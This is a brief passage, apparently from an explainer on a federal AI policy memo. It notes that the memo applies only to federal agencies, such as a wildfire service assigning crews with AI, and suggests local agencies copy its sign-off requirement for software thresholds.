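The memo also binds only federal agencies. It would cover a federal wildfire service that used AI to assign crews, but not a county evacuation office or the Seattle Fire Department. Local agencies can still copy its most useful requirement into their own procedures and ask the official who signs for the software to sign for its threshold too.
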